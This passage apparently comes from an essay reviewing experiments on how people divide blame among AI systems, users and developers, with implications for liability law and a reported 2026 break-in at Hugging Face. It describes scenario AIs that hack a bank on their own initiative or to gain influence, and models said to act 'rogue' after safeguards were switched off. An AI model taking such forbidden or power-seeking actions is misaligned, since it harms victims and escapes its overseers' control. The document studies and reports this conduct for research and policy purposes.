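The fixed total is relevant beyond the questionnaire because courts use one too. A jury first decides whether a company is liable at all, which is more like a separate rating, but under comparative fault it then divides the loss by percentage. If a jury divided a $10 million verdict the way the participants did, the company's own share would be $2.95 million with the ordinary algorithm and $2.32 million with Tony.

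The company would not save that much, though. If it employed the programmer, it would also owe, as employer, the shares of the programmer and the management team, for a total of $8.30 million with the algorithm and $7.87 million with Tony. California's ban on the autonomy defence would probably also stop the jury from assigning a share to the AI. If the jury left the AI out and scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, the company would owe $8.82 million with the algorithm and $8.76 million with Tony.

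Real jurors might not scale the shares so neatly, but the example suggests that a real psychological effect could reduce victims' compensation very little where the law does not count the machine as a defendant. The effect would matter more if it made jurors less willing to find the company liable at all, but the study with separate ratings showed no sign of that.

### An AI that robs a bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American participants, using scenarios closer to the accidents that liability bills address. In the basic scenario, an AI used by millions of people hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank and takes millions of dollars. Participants rated each party's blame separately, from 0 to 100.

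About 160 people read one of three versions. In the first, a user named Henry Brown ordered the AI to break into the bank. In the second, he only asked it to "generate money quickly", and it chose hacking by itself. Brown's blame score fell from 87 when he ordered the crime to 50 when he didn't, while the AI's rose from 47 to 74. In the third, the AI robbed the bank to gain more influence over society. This is close to the power-seeking that worries people who expect humans to lose control of AI, but participants gave the AI a blame score of 73, almost the same as when it had only misread a vague request.

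Those stories had no developer. A later experiment, with 159 people, added one:

| Average blame, 0–100 | User ordered the hack | AI chose to hack |
|---|---|---|
| User | 88 | 36 |
| AI | 49 | 68 |
| Developer | 78 | 82 |

When the AI chose the crime, the user's blame fell by about 50 points and the developer's changed little. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the developer's blame, based on the published figures, runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 13, so a large drop looks unlikely in this setting. Participants seem to have been able to blame both the AI and its developer.

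However, the developer also behaved differently in the two stories, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of autonomy. In the story where the user ordered the hack, the developer had learned in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, and had released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the story where the AI chose to hack, the developer had skipped tests that experts said could have anticipated the failure. Knowingly releasing a dangerous product seems worse than failing to test it. If participants agreed, the AI's autonomy may have added to the developer's blame and offset the milder misconduct. The criminal user in the first story could also have drawn some blame away from the developer.

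Participants rated how well the developer could have foreseen the harm at 81 when the user ordered the hack and 62 when the AI chose it. The lower score could help a developer's legal defence, but the same difference between the scenarios complicates the comparison. The developer in the first scenario had already seen the danger in its own tests, so its higher score may have nothing to do with what the AI did later.

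Participants also never read about a developer who took every known precaution but whose AI robbed a bank anyway. That is the case Weil and the defenders of negligence disagree about, and the AI's autonomy might do much more to excuse the developer there.

A better reply to Carro and Lagnado is that their participants knew what the developer had done wrong. Khlaaf's complaint about OpenAI was that talk of rogue models leaves such facts out, and people can't blame a company for skipping a test they have never heard about. Two of the other results suggest that blame does depend on who or what else is in the story. Adding the developer lowered the user's blame from 50 to 36 in the version where the AI chose to hack. In another experiment, with 160 people, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, and the user's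 blame was only 28. Participants gave the user less blame when the story included more causes, even though they didn't have to divide a fixed total. Whether a developer would benefit in the same way is untested, but the question is relevant to an announcement like OpenAI's, which attributed the break-in to a combination of models.

People blamed a human more than an AI for the same choice, so a company trying to shift blame might do better to point to a person. When the researchers swapped the roles, an AI asked Brown to make money quickly and he decided to hack the bank. His blame score was 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same choice.

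### Wording and facts

Critics object to how companies describe events, but Carro and Lagnado mostly varied the events themselves. A man who asks for money has done less wrong than one who orders a robbery, so blaming him less is sensible and doesn't show confusion about machines. Studies by Joo and by Epstein and colleagues came closer to changing only the description, but even there a reader could take "can make intentional decisions" as a fact about the system.

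Research on driverless cars has the same difficulty, and its findings are mixed. Joo cites studies in which people who saw a car as more autonomous put more blame on some of the parties behind it, such as its manufacturer or the government. Epstein and colleagues cite a study in which participants thought it more permissible for an autonomous car to harm a pedestrian than for a human driver to do so. The second finding is more worrying for victims because it suggests that people may sometimes judge the harm itself less severely, whoever they blame for it.

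### Distraction is a separate question

The critics also complain that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms, and this claim has had a much larger test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, reported its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits.

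Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about current harms. Hoes said in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense" of attention to present ones.

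Hoes and Gilardi's study is good evidence against one form of the distraction complaint, but it has almost no bearing on blame because it asked how concerned people were, not whom they held responsible. Someone can remain worried about biased hiring software and still think the software is at fault rather than the company selling it.

Individual concern also differs from institutional attention, because a reader can worry about two things at once more easily than a legislative committee can write two bills in a session. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly points out that the experiments don't establish what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' priorities. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI have made well-documented social and environmental harms less visible.

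### Jurors, legislators and much larger harms

The participants in these blame experiments read a few paragraphs and answered alone, and Carro and Lagnado paid theirs less than a pound. A juror hears lawyers for both sides, sees the company's internal messages, receives instructions from a judge and deliberates with up to eleven other people. If the company had ignored warnings, the plaintiff's lawyer would spend days on those warnings. An impression left by the word "rogue" is therefore more likely to last among people who read only the headline than among jurors.

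None of these experiments recruited legislators, who, unlike the participants, have staff, lobbyists and voters to listen to. The closest link is indirect. Epstein and colleagues suggest that policymakers can use studies of public opinion to predict how people will react to a policy. A senator who thinks voters blame OpenAI has a reason to introduce a liability bill, whatever his own view.

The harms were also small. The worst was a theft of several million dollars, which any large developer could repay. After a disaster that killed thousands, people might search harder for a human to punish, or they might find the machine so frightening that they saw the company as another victim. The power-seeking version of the bank robbery is slight evidence against the second reaction, since a more alarming motive didn't increase the AI's blame. But that story involved the same damage as the others and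 had no developer to rate.

### Whom people blamed for the 2026 break-ins

It isn't clear whether any pollster has asked the public whom it holds responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Commentators have mostly predicted how other people would react. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, said that describing an AI agent as acting on its own deflects some criticism from OpenAI, even though switching off safeguards is "a human decision" (The Korea Times, *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models*, 2026). Klingebiel told Straight Arrow News that such storytelling works because journalists are on deadline. Both may be right about the coverage, but neither had measured what readers concluded from it.

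Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University told The Korea Times that the AI did the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell". He also compared the test to telling a student to be as bad as possible, locking the room and leaving for the weekend. His description doesn't fit the critics' pattern, because a reader could conclude both that the AI was remarkably independent and that the people who set up the test were foolish.

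More recently, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that official inquiries risk building the company's defence for it if they concentrate on the model's behaviour and neglect the test environment and management's decisions. Blame ratings would not detect this effect, because an investigator could be certain that OpenAI was responsible and still request the agents' message logs when the useful evidence was in the managers' emails.

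Researchers could use OpenAI's documents to run a better experiment. They could describe the break-in with or without the word "rogue", and with or without the warnings that staff missed in May and June, to separate the effect of the word from the effect of leaving out facts. They could ask for separate ratings of the company, its managers, the individual engineers and the models. Joo collected ratings of a company and a programmer but not a user, while Carro and Lagnado collected ratings of a user and a developer but not an individual engineer. To test the criticism about investigators, researchers could give lawyers the same versions and ask which documents they would request first.
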